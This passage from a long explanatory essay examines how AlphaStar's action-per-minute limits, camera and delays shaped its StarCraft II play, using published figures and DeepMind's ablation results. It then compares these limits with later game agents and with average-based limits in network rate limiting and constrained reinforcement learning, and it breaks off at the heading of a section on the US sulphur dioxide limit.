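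A one-second burst is useful for tasks such as scattering a tightly packed group of units before an explosion hits. It is less useful for pulling damaged Stalkers out of a long fight, because the agent can't know which Stalker to move until the enemy has fired and so needs to spread its orders over the fight.

In the simplified example of such a fight, controlling one group of Stalkers took about two orders a second, or ten in five seconds. Two groups needed 20 orders, which left two actions under the new limit of 22 to move the camera between them. Three groups needed 30, well within the old cap of 50 but above the new limit, so AlphaStar would have struggled to repeat its three-sided attack on MaNa's Immortals with the same degree of control.

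### The camera, the delays and the professionals' advice

The camera also made that attack harder. The December agents received full detail about every visible unit on the map, while the 2019 agents received it only for units inside a movable view of 32 by 20 game units. For each enemy unit outside the view, they received little more than its owner and position. Cloaked enemies outside the view did not appear at all, so AlphaStar could no longer notice a Dark Templar there.

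Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge several ways AlphaStar still differed from a human player. It could select any set of its own units anywhere on the map and aim many orders at places outside its view. According to the paper, only certain actions, such as placing buildings, were limited to the view, although Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar could not act outside it. AlphaStar also received details that people have to infer or remember, such as how soon an enemy unit could fire again.

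AlphaStar aimed less precisely than a person inside the view. It chose target points on a 256-by-256 grid laid over the map, and Vinyals estimated its accuracy at about half the width of a mid-sized unit. But it still selected units from a list, which ruled out misclicks.

The computing and communication delay was about 110 milliseconds, close to the 100 that Silver had given for the December agents. The average wait that AlphaStar chose between observations had grown from 250 milliseconds to 370, so it looked at the game about 160 times a minute instead of 240. That is an average of 13 to 14 times every five seconds, well below the limit of 22 actions, so AlphaStar usually did not use all the actions it was allowed. It could still choose shorter waits in a fight.

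AlphaStar trained without the 110-millisecond delay. It learned to control its units in games where its orders took effect sooner, so anything that depended on exact timing may have worked slightly less well against people.

DeepMind worked out the limit, the camera and the delays with professional players and Blizzard employees. Korzekwa, writing before DeepMind had published the numbers, thought such advice would probably produce a good limit if the professionals could watch or play the agent while DeepMind adjusted it. He was less confident that they could pick a good number just by thinking about it, since he had found this hard himself. TLO later described how AlphaStar's strategies changed soon after DeepMind introduced the limits, which suggests that he watched it play as DeepMind tightened them.

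David Choi, one of the paper's lead authors, discussed the choice of such constraints in his University of Waterloo master's thesis, *AlphaStar: Considerations and Human-like Constraints for Deep Learning Game Interfaces* (2020). He argued that changing how a player interacts with a game can change the problem the game poses. Chess without a time limit becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search, and chess with a microsecond per move mostly tests how efficient the program's code is. Choi treated fairness as a useful sign that researchers are still working on the problem that made the game interesting.

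He also wanted the interface to be expressive enough for the game's complexities and suitable for a neural network to learn. These aims can conflict with making it human-like. Combining a selection, an order and a target in one action simplifies the network's task, but it also means that 22 agent actions can count as up to 66 on Blizzard's counter.

### The ladder test

AlphaStar played through anonymous accounts on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, where the normal matchmaking chose its opponents and maps. Blizzard told players in a notice that the games would count towards their ratings as usual. Blizzard's stated reason for the anonymity, quoted in PC Gamer's *The StarCraft 2 AI that kicked ass in January is joining the European competitive ladder*, was to keep the games as close as possible to ordinary ones.

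DeepMind tested agents from three stages of training. Those trained only to imitate people had an average MMR of 3,699, above 84% of players. A second set, trained in the league for 27 days, played up to 60 games with each race, but DeepMind stopped that test early because the accounts had lost their anonymity after 50 games. The final agents, trained in the league for 44 days, played 30 games with each race from several accounts, partly to avoid recognition.

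| Race | Rating | Games won | Share of ranked players below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 99.76% |

The comparison group was the roughly 90,000 players active enough to be placed in a league on the European server. With only thirty games, chance alone could easily move each rating by 250 to 300 points in either direction under the formula that Vinyals and colleagues used.

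Speed alone cannot explain these results. The agents trained only by imitation also chose their own timing and picked units from a list, but they rated more than 2,300 points lower on average. League training must have improved something other than speed, though it may also have taught the final agents to use their actions better in fights.

The ratings don't show how much the stricter limit weakened AlphaStar. All three are below TLO's average of 6,336, and the December agents had beaten him 5–0. But he was not playing his usual race in those games, and the 2019 agents had to handle a camera, all three races and four maps. "Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning" also notes that the ladder test did not measure how well a person could exploit AlphaStar's weaknesses over repeated games.

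### Action rates of AlphaStar and people

Vinyals and colleagues published the action rates of the final agents and of human players in games on Battle.net. They state that AlphaStar's peaks were substantially lower than people's, so the rows with the lower peaks are AlphaStar's. The 99.9% column gives the rate that a player exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

| Race and player | Average APM | 99.9% | Maximum |
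|---|---|---|---|
| Terran, AlphaStar | 200 | 554 | 755 |
| Terran, humans | 260 | 789 | 890 |
| Protoss, AlphaStar | 205 | 537 | 621 |
| Protoss, humans | 234 | 907 | 1,814 |
| Zerg, AlphaStar | 259 | 823 | 1,192 |
| Zerg, humans | 317 | 1,663 | 4,199 |

AlphaStar's figures are lower in every column, but people waste more of their actions. The comparison is different when it uses the game's own count of effective actions per minute (EPM).

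| Race and player | Average EPM | 99.9% | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran, AlphaStar | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran, humans | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss, AlphaStar | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| Protoss, humans | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg, AlphaStar | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Zerg, humans | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

On average, AlphaStar gave effective commands slightly faster than people did, by 3% with Zerg and 13% with Protoss. About nine in ten of its actions were effective with Terran and Protoss, and about eight in ten with Zerg, compared with around two-thirds for people.

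AlphaStar's effective peaks were still 27% below the human ones for Terran and 48% below for Zerg in the 99.9% column. However, the highest human Zerg rate falls only from 4,199 to 4,166, so held-down keys probably inflate the effective peaks too.

The Zerg agent's maximum of 1,192 APM is also higher than the 792 that 22 full orders in five seconds would produce. Free duplicates and repeated orders could account for the difference, since Zerg players often train many units at once. The paper doesn't give the period each rate covers, so a burst shorter than five seconds could also explain the difference.

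These figures show how high AlphaStar's peaks were but, like the averages DeepMind gave in January, don't separate fights from the rest of the game.

Korzekwa looked at some ladder replays that players had posted of games against opponents they believed were AlphaStar. The highest peaks he found were about 380 APM, and these occurred outside combat. In AlphaStar's December 2018 wins over MaNa, the lowest combat peak in any game had been just under 500 APM. AlphaStar had apparently become slower in combat, where its speed had mattered most.

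His reading was much less thorough than his earlier study, and he could not be certain that every suspected account belonged to AlphaStar. A rate of 380 APM is also about 32 commands in five seconds, above the limit of 22. The replay software may have counted some of the agent's actions more than once, or the commands may have included duplicates.

### Why the play looked human

In a statement published with the paper, TLO wrote that AlphaStar had excellent and precise control but "doesn't feel superhuman". He added that it was certainly not on a level "that a human couldn't theoretically achieve". He found that AlphaStar, with its limited camera, sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places at once.

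TLO had lost to the earlier version, so he could compare the two from experience. But he had also co-authored the paper and advised on the limits he was judging. His standard was generous too, since it allowed manoeuvres that are theoretically possible for a person but that nobody manages reliably in a real game.

The other professionals DeepMind quoted had also advised the team. MaNa thought the new restrictions made the games compelling, though he could still spot weaknesses. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer wrote that AlphaStar had the reflexes and speed of the best professionals. Its ratings were below the very top, so if he was right, its speed was still better than some of its other skills.

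Players on the ladder offer more independent evidence. Korzekwa pointed out that superhuman control would have given AlphaStar away and spoiled the blind test, so DeepMind had a practical reason to choose a realistic limit. Some players did identify suspected AlphaStar accounts, but it was odd habits that stood out rather than speed. The main clue in the replays was that the player never used control groups, which strong players set up so they can select several units with one key. Lowko, a Dutch player who broadcasts his games, became suspicious when his opponent lifted its buildings off the ground after the game was clearly lost and dropped workers into his base to fight.

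AlphaStar could look human even though the limit allowed a one-second burst, partly because an agent that used all its actions in one second could not respond for the next four, which is a long time in a fight. An agent with 50 actions could react very quickly and still have some left for the next few seconds, but an agent with 22 often did better to spread them out.

The training penalty for departing from human play probably helped as well. Vinyals and colleagues write that AlphaStar did not seem to exploit its ability to select units anywhere, and they attribute this to the influence of human games. The penalty may have discouraged unusual bursts too, but it was not enough by itself, because DeepMind had used a similar one in December 2018, when AlphaStar fought much faster.

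The usual measurements could also have hidden some bursts. If AlphaStar gave 22 commands in one second and none in the next four, a graph that counted each command once in five-second bins would average them to 264 APM. That is in the middle of the range Korzekwa found for professionals in combat, although Blizzard's counter could show up to 792 for the same commands. TLO, watching the units, might still have noticed 22 of them responding within a second. DeepMind released the replays of all its ladder games, so researchers could check for such bursts by counting the commands given in each second of a fight.

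TLO noticed a change in strategy as well as in control. He told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar's play before the limits had been "a little bit degenerate", often relying on one type of unit and a single perfectly executed attack. He saw more varied strategies very soon after DeepMind introduced the action limits. He thought a program might show more intelligence when it had less mechanical skill.

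The timing supports him, but DeepMind had changed more than the limit by October 2019. The new league included agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, and DeepMind rewarded the main agents for following many different strategies taken from human games. Either change could have made AlphaStar's play more varied, regardless of the limit. To isolate the limit's effect, DeepMind had to train agents that differed only in how many actions they could take.

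## Experiments with looser and tighter limits

DeepMind tested looser and tighter limits in a small experiment, published in the 2019 *Nature* paper. It trained agents under seven limits, from no actions at all to unlimited actions. The agents with the normal limit or half of it did best. Those with a tenth or a quarter of the normal limit played worse, as did those with double the limit or no limit. The agents played only other programs, so the results give little direct evidence of how AlphaStar beat two professionals in 2018.

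### Seven limits in a reduced setup

Training the full league took 44 days, so Vinyals and colleagues used a smaller setup for their ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. All games were Protoss against Protoss on one map, Kairos Junction. Each agent trained for at most 10<sup>10</sup> steps, which takes a little over two days at the full league's speed of about 50,000 steps a second. It played half its games against its current self and half against older versions, favouring those that were hardest to beat. The setup left out the league's "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the main ones.

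The paper rates each agent on 11,000 games against a fixed set of test opponents. Some opponents follow one of 17 hand-picked strategies, such as building flying units early, and the rest are 40 early Protoss agents from the full league. On the Elo scale used, a bot that never acts has a rating of 0.

| Limit | Actions in five seconds | Actions in a minute | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
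| 10% | 2.2 | 26 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 66 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 132 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 264 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 528 | 1,411 |
| None | no cap | no cap | 1,392 |

The paper gives the limits only as percentages. The action counts here are those percentages of the limit of 22 actions per five seconds, and don't account for any limits over longer periods. The paper doesn't explain how a limit of 2.2 actions worked in practice.

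With 11,000 games, chance in the games moves a rating by only about ten points. The four-point gap between half the limit and the full limit is therefore too small to be meaningful, while the drops of 121 points at a quarter of the limit and 129 points at double the limit are real differences between those particular agents. Chance in training could also have affected the ratings, since two agents trained in the same way can turn out differently and the paper gives only one rating for each limit. But the two loosest settings produced similar ratings, which makes a fluke less likely.

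The drops are moderate. A lead of 129 points means winning about 58% of games under the paper's formula, or 68% under the usual chess formula, which has 10 in place of the mathematical constant e.

### How little speed the agents needed

An agent with two actions every five seconds can hardly control individual units. In the simplified fight described earlier, keeping one group of Stalkers alive took about ten actions. The low rating at 10% also fits Vinyals's remark that early agents under very low limits did not micromanage their units.

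Even so, this agent rated 1,145 points, far above the built-in Elite opponent's 603. It also outrated an agent trained only to imitate people, which scored 936 and presumably played under the full limit. Reinforcement learning had evidently taught it enough about what to build and when to attack to make up for having only 26 actions a minute.

The result at 50% is more informative about bursts. Eleven actions in five seconds are barely enough to manage one group of Stalkers, and 132 a minute is fewer than the 160 times a minute that the final AlphaStar looked at the game, so the limit must often have forced the agent to leave something undone. Yet doubling the limit brought no measurable gain, which means the twelfth to twenty-second actions in a five-second stretch added almost nothing against these opponents. In the budget model, the value of extra orders in a fight fell quickly.

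### Why a looser limit could make an agent worse

An agent allowed 44 actions in five seconds can still keep to the normal limit of 22, so its best possible play cannot be worse under the looser limit. If training always found the best play, ratings would rise or stay level as the limit loosened. The drop in ratings must therefore come from what the agents learned in the training time they had.

Vinyals and colleagues call the result unexpected and suggest that the agent possibly "spends more effort on refining micro-tactics than on learning diverse strategies". When an agent can take many actions, better control of its units quickly wins it more games. Training then strengthens that control, and the agent has less reason to try a different army or opening. Under a tighter limit, the agent sooner reaches the point where better control no longer wins it more games.

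Such a narrow agent would have done badly against the test opponents, many of which followed unusual strategies that require a specific response. In another of the paper's ablations, removing the reward for following strategies taken from human games lowered the rating from 1,540 to 1,400, about as much as removing the action limit did. This gives a rough idea of how much variety matters. TLO also found AlphaStar's strategies more varied soon after DeepMind introduced the limits, which fits this explanation.

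None of this is direct evidence, however. The paper doesn't compare the armies or openings that agents chose under different limits, and at least two other explanations are possible.

One possible explanation is that the faster agents played fewer games. DeepMind fixed the number of training steps, and an agent takes one step each time it looks at the game and acts. At 160 steps a minute, a ten-minute game uses 1,600, so 10<sup>10</sup> steps cover about 6 million games. An agent that acts twice as often plays half as many games. It also has twice as many actions per game to consider when working out which ones led to a win.

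The other possibility is that an agent without a limit trained against faster opponents than it met in testing. It learned by playing equally fast copies of itself, so it may have prepared for attacks that slower opponents never make. The test opponents came from DeepMind's other training runs and presumably kept to the normal limit.

DeepMind could distinguish between these explanations by training the agents for longer. If the agents with looser limits had played too few games, they should catch up. If they were stuck relying on micro, they might stay behind even after many more games, and they should build a less varied mix of units.

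### What the ablation implies for the 2018 matches

The agent with double the limit is the closest match to the December 2018 agents. It could take 44 actions in five seconds, while the old cap allowed 50. It was weaker than the agent limited to 22, which might suggest that the old cap gave AlphaStar no advantage over MaNa.

The value of speed depends on the opponent. Superhuman control might add little against a program that also has it, yet might still decide a game against a person. Vinyals and colleagues report no games between people and the agents in this ablation, so the results don't show how much speed helps against people.

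The December agents also trained for longer, in a 14-day league. If longer training eventually gives an agent both good control and good strategy, the disadvantage of a loose limit may shrink or disappear.

The experiment counts against one part of Pietikäinen's theory, that DeepMind needed a loose cap to get an agent that could fight at all. At least with the 2019 training method, an agent limited to 11 actions in five seconds was as strong as any of the others. The experiment also supports Irpan's suspicion that superhuman control of Stalkers could keep AlphaStar from learning better strategies. If so, the 2018 cap may have made AlphaStar's fights look less human and also made its strategy worse.

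To show how much speed contributed to the wins, DeepMind would need to test agents against people. It could train new agents under each cap, keeping everything else as it was in December, and have the same professionals play all of them without knowing which cap each agent had.

### The imitation-only agent under different caps

In a separate test, DeepMind took the agent trained only to imitate people and had it play against itself under caps from 0 to 200% of the normal limit. Vinyals and colleagues conclude that their limit did not affect this agent's performance.

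The imitation test changes the limit on one network without retraining it, whereas the ablation trains a separate network to win under each limit. The ablation results therefore also reflect how each network adapted to its limit.

With a fixed network, a cap matters only when it blocks a command the agent would otherwise have given. An agent that copies people's timing and combines several of their clicks into one command will rarely need more than 22 different commands in five seconds. The test therefore shows that the limit leaves room for ordinary human-like play, as a cap of 50 presumably would too. The test cannot show how an agent would use the spare actions, because this agent has never been rewarded for winning and has no reason to save up actions for a fight.

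The chart's caption does not specify what limit, if any, the other copy of the agent had. If it had none, an even result at 100% means that the limit did not weaken the agent. If it played under the normal limit, the result at 100% would be even whatever that limit was, and the evidence that the limit did not weaken the agent would have to be that higher settings made no difference.

### Limits in agents that followed AlphaStar

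Most later StarCraft II projects have not adopted DeepMind's kind of limit. Some report their agents' measured speeds, some use a different unit of action, and many of those built on language models pause the game while the model chooses an action.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, described an agent from the Chinese company Tencent that followed AlphaStar's design with far less computing power. It played only Zerg on one map and won 35 of 36 games against four invited players, two from Master, the second-highest league, and two from Grandmaster. The paper compares its speed with that of AlphaStar's Zerg agent:

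| | TStarBot-X | AlphaStar, Zerg |
|---|---|---|
| Average APM | 232 | 259 |
| Average EPM | 196 | 211 |
| Highest APM | 609 | 1,192 |
| Highest EPM | 519 | 823 |

These measurements come from the games against people, and Han and colleagues helpfully include peaks as well as averages. But they don't say in their comparison how long a period the peaks cover, and TStarBot-X had no camera to move, so all of its actions could go into giving orders.

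DeepMind was less specific about the limit in 2023. In their paper on agents that learn only from recorded games, Mathieu and colleagues explain that acting at every game step would be unfair to people, and that throttling keeps the agent from issuing too many actions per second. They don't give the limit in their description of the interface, but they do say that the repeat setting allowed up to four copies of an order in a single game step. If the 2019 agents had the same option, 22 actions in five seconds could become 88 orders, or 1,056 a minute, not far below the Zerg agent's peak of 1,192 APM.

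The most precise proposal for a new limit came from outside DeepMind, in Liu's *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (2021). Liu argued for capping effective actions over the past five seconds, because a whole-game average is not enough. A cap of 180 EPM would allow 15 effective actions in any five seconds. Liu also suggested trying 150 and 120, hoping that agents would learn more efficient strategies.

Liu based the case for effective actions per minute (EPM) on 90 replays of AlphaStar's ladder games. In the Protoss games, AlphaStar had lower average actions per minute (APM) than its opponents but higher EPM (182 to 154), the same pattern as in DeepMind's own figures. At one moment in one game, the human player had an APM of 461 and an EPM of 48, while AlphaStar's APM and EPM were both 221.

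Liu then estimated that, excluding camera movements, AlphaStar gave 58% more effective commands than its opponents. This figure is probably too high. Liu multiplied each side's EPM by the share of its actions that were not camera movements, but Blizzard's APM counter already excludes those movements. If its EPM counter does too, the calculation removes them twice, and AlphaStar's real lead in the Protoss games was about 18%.

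DeepMind's ablation produced equally strong agents with caps of 11 and 22, so the proposed cap of 15 would probably do little to weaken an agent against other programs. It would still permit a burst, because an agent issuing one command per game step could use all 15 in about 0.7 seconds.

### Language models as players

Since 2023, many StarCraft II agents have used large language models, which read a text description of the game and reply with a command. These agents are slower than AlphaStar, so their designers worry less about superhuman speed than about whether the model can respond quickly enough for the game.

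*DSGBench* (2025), a set of strategy games for testing such agents, includes APM among its scores. It averages both APM and EPM over the whole game, so neither score shows bursts.

Many of these agents also pause the game while they choose an action. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* that this is the usual practice, and that it puts the quality of decisions ahead of real-time limits on APM. Their own agent does the same. For each decision, a language model proposes an action, a second model predicts the state of the game five seconds later, and the first model then keeps or revises its choice. In a running game, the situation could change before this process finished. Pausing gives the agent unlimited time to make each decision in a battle, an advantage that a cap on actions doesn't remove.

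*OmniGameArena* (2026), a benchmark for other video games, includes a mode that pauses the game during each decision but then moves the clock forward by the time the model took. In one competitive game, this cut each player from about 42 actions to about 18, and matches became low-scoring and often ended in draws.

In *JEV-Star*, by Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), the game keeps running while the agent chooses commands. The agent combines JEV, a fast model that picks from a list of possible commands, with the language model GPT-6, which sets longer-term goals. JEV receives at most one request per second of real time and chooses one command each time, which can be "wait". This limit leaves almost no room for a burst of decisions, because the agent cannot save up unused requests.

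The system won all four of its games against built-in opponents that do not cheat, including two against the strongest such opponent. It made 2,871 decisions in these games, and 1,955 of them were to wait. The other 916 were made over 53 minutes of game time, or about 17 a minute, which is fewer than DeepMind's 10% agent could make.

The two numbers are not comparable, though. A decision in JEV-Star is a high-level command such as "attack" or "expand", which ordinary game code turns into orders for individual units. Ma and colleagues count decisions separately from those orders and leave out some of what the code does automatically, such as assigning workers. The cap on requests limits how often the model can make a new decision, but not how fast the units receive orders.

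In their battle tests, by contrast, the model controls each unit directly. The game waits until the model has chosen an action for every living unit, then advances eight steps, or about 0.36 seconds. A team of ten units can therefore receive 28 commands per second of game time, or 140 in five seconds, almost three times AlphaStar's cap of December 2018. The agent still won only 7 of 105 battles. Like the Overmind, it chose its commands badly, so the high rate helped little.

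Language models can also write bots instead of playing the game themselves. In McPheeters (2026), *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, each model has one hour to write a bot for the first StarCraft. The finished bot plays on its own and can give orders at a program's speed. The best model's bots won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest bots written by people.

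## Other limits stated as totals or averages

AlphaStar's limits capped the number of actions over a period but did not restrict how the agent spread them within it. Internet providers, reinforcement learning researchers and environmental regulators also set limits on totals or averages. In all three fields, some people found that such a limit allowed harmful peaks, and they changed it or added another.

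Whether a peak matters depends on how harm grows with the amount. Suppose x<sub>t</sub> is the amount used or released in second t and h(x<sub>t</sub>) is the harm it does, so the total harm is ∑ h(x<sub>t</sub>). If every unit does the same harm k, then h(x) = kx and the total harm is k times the total amount, so a limit on the total sets an exact limit on the harm, however the amount is spread over time. If harm grows faster than the amount, the same total does more harm when it is concentrated in less time. With h(x) = x², ten units spread evenly over ten seconds do 10 points of harm, while ten units in one second do 100.

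AlphaStar's bursts don't quite fit this formula, because their effect depended mainly on whether they came during a fight.

### Network rate limits

Internet providers limit how much data a customer can send or receive, often with a token bucket. The bucket is a counter that gains tokens at a steady rate r, up to a maximum of b. Sending one unit of data uses one token. When there are too few tokens, the limiter either drops the data or delays it until more tokens arrive.

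At the start of any interval the bucket holds at most b tokens, and it gains at most r·t more over the next t seconds. The amount of data A(t) that a customer sends in that time therefore satisfies

A(t) ≤ b + r·t.

Over a long interval, the burst size b hardly matters, and the average rate is at most slightly above r. Over a very short interval, r·t is close to zero, so the largest burst is about b. An operator can therefore set the burst size and the long-run rate separately. The internet standard *General Characterization Parameters for Integrated Service Network Elements* (Shenker and Wroclawski, 1997) lists the two as separate parameters, along with a peak rate.

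*Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997) applies the bound to every interval, whenever it starts. This prevents a sender from doubling a burst by timing it around a reset, which is possible when a limit applies to fixed blocks of time.

A customer might have a line that carries 100 megabits a second and a bucket that holds 100 megabits and refills at 10 megabits a second. After a quiet spell the bucket is full. If the customer then sends at the line's full speed, the bucket loses a net 90 megabits a second and is empty after about 1.1 seconds. During that time the customer sends data at ten times the long-run rate. Over a full minute the customer can send at most 700 megabits, an average of 11.7 megabits a second, so a one-minute average would barely show the burst.

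A second bucket can slow the burst down. It refills at a higher rate p, the peak rate, but holds very little, ideally just one packet (the small block in which networks send data). Each packet then needs tokens from both buckets. Shenker and colleagues give the combined bound as

A(t) ≤ M + min[p·t, r·t + b − M],

where M is the size of the largest packet. The table shows the most the customer could send, in megabits, with a peak rate of 20 megabits a second and packets of up to 0.012 megabits.

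| Period | One bucket | Two buckets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 10 | 2 |
| 1 second | 100 | 20 |
| 10 seconds | 200 | 200 |
| 60 seconds | 700 | 700 |

The second bucket cuts the one-second maximum by four-fifths without changing the totals over ten seconds or a minute. The customer can still use the whole burst allowance, but doing so now takes ten seconds instead of about one.

Some burst always remains, because the second bucket has a size too. *A Two Rate Three Color Marker* (Heinanen and Guerin, 1999) lets the operator choose the size of both buckets. If the peak-rate bucket in the example held 5 megabits, the customer could send 7 megabits in a tenth of a second instead of 2. The bucket can't be smaller than the largest packet, or that packet would never get through.

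Heinanen and Guerin also grade packets instead of only accepting or refusing them. Their limiter marks a packet red if the peak-rate bucket has too few tokens, yellow if only the long-run bucket does, and green if both have enough. A provider might discard red packets, deliver yellow ones if there is room, and rarely drop green ones. This makes the peak limit strict and the long-run limit flexible, which suits a network where extra data does no harm while the line is idle. Their *A Single Rate Three Color Marker* (1999) describes a simpler scheme that distinguishes small bursts from large ones but sets no peak rate, because both buckets refill at the same rate.

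A single token bucket with r = 5 actions a second and b = 25 would have left AlphaStar less room for a ten-second burst than the caps of December 2018. It allows 50 actions in five seconds and 100 in fifteen, the same as DeepMind's two shortest caps. But because a token bucket limits intervals of every length, it allows only 75 actions in ten seconds, where those caps allowed 100. Over a full minute it is slightly looser, allowing 325 actions instead of 300.

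Both the total and the peak of a customer's traffic can cause problems in a network. The total determines how much shared capacity the customer takes up over an evening, while the peak affects how long data has to wait, because a queue forms when data arrives faster than the equipment can forward it.

According to Shenker and colleagues, if the network reserves a rate R for the customer, and R is at least r, the longest wait is b/R, plus small delays in the equipment. Ignoring those delays, the single bucket in the example allows a wait of up to 5 seconds with 20 megabits a second reserved. Adding the second bucket lowers this limit to 0.6 milliseconds, because data then never arrives faster than the network can forward it, apart from a single packet.

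Programs that transfer data tend to speed up until they lose packets, so a full bucket produces a burst even though the software usually isn't designed to exploit the rule. Providers may welcome these bursts. *ShaperProbe*, a study based on more than a million test runs by customers of 5,700 internet providers, notes that a provider can advertise short bursts above the paid rate as a free extra.

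*Efficient Policy-Rich Rate Enforcement with Phantom Queues* (Tahir, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in choosing the bucket size for limiters that drop excess data. If the bucket is too small, the customer's average speed falls below the rate the provider meant to allow, because most programs slow down after losing packets. A bucket large enough to avoid this can allow bursts many times faster than that rate.

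Holding data in a queue gives the provider better control over both bursts and the long-run rate, but takes more computing. In Tahir and colleagues' measurements, a queue used 322 processor cycles per packet, compared with 28 for dropping the excess. They built a system that tracks the length of an imaginary queue without storing any data. When a customer sends too fast, the system fills the imaginary queue with dummy packets, which stops the burst without lowering the long-run rate. The bursts it let through were up to 18 times smaller than those from an ordinary limiter that drops data, and it was seven times as efficient as a real queue.

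Companies that sell access to AI models often combine limits over several lengths of time. *Rate limits*, Anthropic's guide for customers whose programs use Claude, says the company uses token buckets and may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. A separate "ramp limit" caps how far a customer's use can rise above its recent peak, and a burst of a few seconds can trigger it. Most customers also have a monthly spending cap, which doesn't need to account for peaks because the size of a bill depends only on the total.

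### Cost limits in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a limit often applies to an average over many runs. Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each step t the agent is in a state s<sub>t</sub>, chooses an action a<sub>t</sub> and receives a reward. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A constrained Markov decision process also attaches a cost to each action and sets a limit d on the expected total cost. The aim is to find a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that achieves the

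maximum of E[∑ γ<sup>t</sup> r(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)], subject to E[∑ γ<sup>t</sup> c(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)] ≤ d.

Here r is the reward, c is the cost and E is the average over all the runs the policy could produce. The number γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later steps.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, traces the framework to Altman (1999), who set out the mathematical theory, and Achiam and colleagues (2017), who developed constrained policy optimization, a way to train neural networks under such limits. This method changes the policy in small steps and bounds how far each step can exceed the limit.

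According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that loses 100 points of reward for a collision may still choose to collide when it expects to gain more than that elsewhere. Treating collisions as a separate cost with its own limit prevents the agent from offsetting extra collisions with reward, but the limit applies only on average.

Suppose a delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 for every second it spends too close to people, and its expected cost per run must be no more than 10. (For simplicity, later steps count as much as earlier ones.) In nine runs out of ten the floor is empty and the cost is zero. In the tenth there is a crowd in the way. If the robot waits, it incurs no cost but gains nothing. If it pushes through, it gains 50 points of reward and incurs a cost of 100. A robot that always pushes through has an expected cost of

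0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.

The robot meets the limit exactly on average, but in one run out of ten it reaches ten times the limit. Training encourages this because using the allowance increases the robot's reward only when it pushes through a crowd. The robot saves its allowance for crowded runs for the same reason that AlphaStar saved actions for fights.

Other kinds of limit restrict the robot more tightly. In the table, C is the cost of one run.

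| Kind of limit | Condition | Share of runs in which the robot can push through | Average gain per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average of C is at most 10 | 10% | 5 points |
| High probability | C is at most 10 in at least 95% of runs | 5% | 2.5 points |
| Worst tail | Average of C over the costliest 10% of runs is at most 10 | 1% | 0.5 points |
| Every step | The robot is never too close to anyone | None | 0 points |

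A high-probability limit controls how often a run goes over, but not by how much. If pushing through had a cost of 1,000 instead of 100, the robot could still do it in 5% of runs, while the limit on expected cost would allow it in only 1%. Researchers can raise the required probability from 95% to 99.9%, but the remaining 0.1% of runs could still be arbitrarily bad.

The tail limit accounts for severity by capping the average cost of the worst 10% of runs, which researchers call the conditional value at risk. If pushing through had a cost of 1,000, this limit would allow it in only one run in a thousand. But because the limit applies to an average, milder runs within that 10% can still offset a terrible one.

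A limit at every step leaves no such gap. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) calls an expected-cost limit weaker than a limit at every step, and notes that many methods built on expected cost don't by themselves guarantee that an agent stays safe throughout a run. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of an industrial process that must stay below a maximum temperature. An expected-cost limit keeps the average cost of overheating low over many runs, but can still allow overheating in a single run.

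Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that violations can be frequent even when the average cost is within the limit. Their method adds a safety margin to the average cost and requires the sum to stay below the limit d. It sets the margin by fitting a statistical curve to the runs with above-average costs and estimating how high the rare costs can get. In the robot example, a margin large enough to cover a crowded run would be 90, which brings the sum to 100, far above the limit of 10.

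The paper proves that its method breaks the limit less often than methods based on expected cost. In experiments, the method greatly reduced violations during training while earning competitive rewards. The paper also finds that the common shortcut of assuming costs follow a bell curve describes the worst runs poorly, so a tail limit based on that assumption may be looser than it appears.

Papers still usually start with a limit on expected cost. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains agents on recorded data, accepts a policy if its expected total cost is within the limit. *SGPC* (2026) also limits expected cost. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst runs, as a possible replacement that would account for rare events. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training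 Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) makes that replacement.

Stricter limits reduce reward, as the last column of the table shows. They can also be harder to learn, because an agent needs examples of rare disasters to estimate how bad they are. Gao and colleagues note that collecting these examples often takes risky or expensive exploration, so they train more often on the few available. A limit at every step instead requires the agent or its designers to know in advance which actions are safe in each situation.

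The right kind of limit depends on what is being limited. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a drone with several kinds at once. The drone must avoid collisions at every moment, because a single collision can destroy it. Its communication delays may need only a statistical limit over a window of time, while the limit on its battery reserve applies to the total over the whole mission.

Limits on reinforcement learning agents are the closest case to AlphaStar, because the agent optimises directly against its limit. But AlphaStar's cap applied within every game, so the agent couldn't exceed it in one game and make up for it in another. A limit on the expected number of actions would have been much looser. If the limit were an expected 300 actions a minute, an agent could use 1,200 a minute in one game out of five and 75 in the others.

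### The US limit on sulphur dioxide

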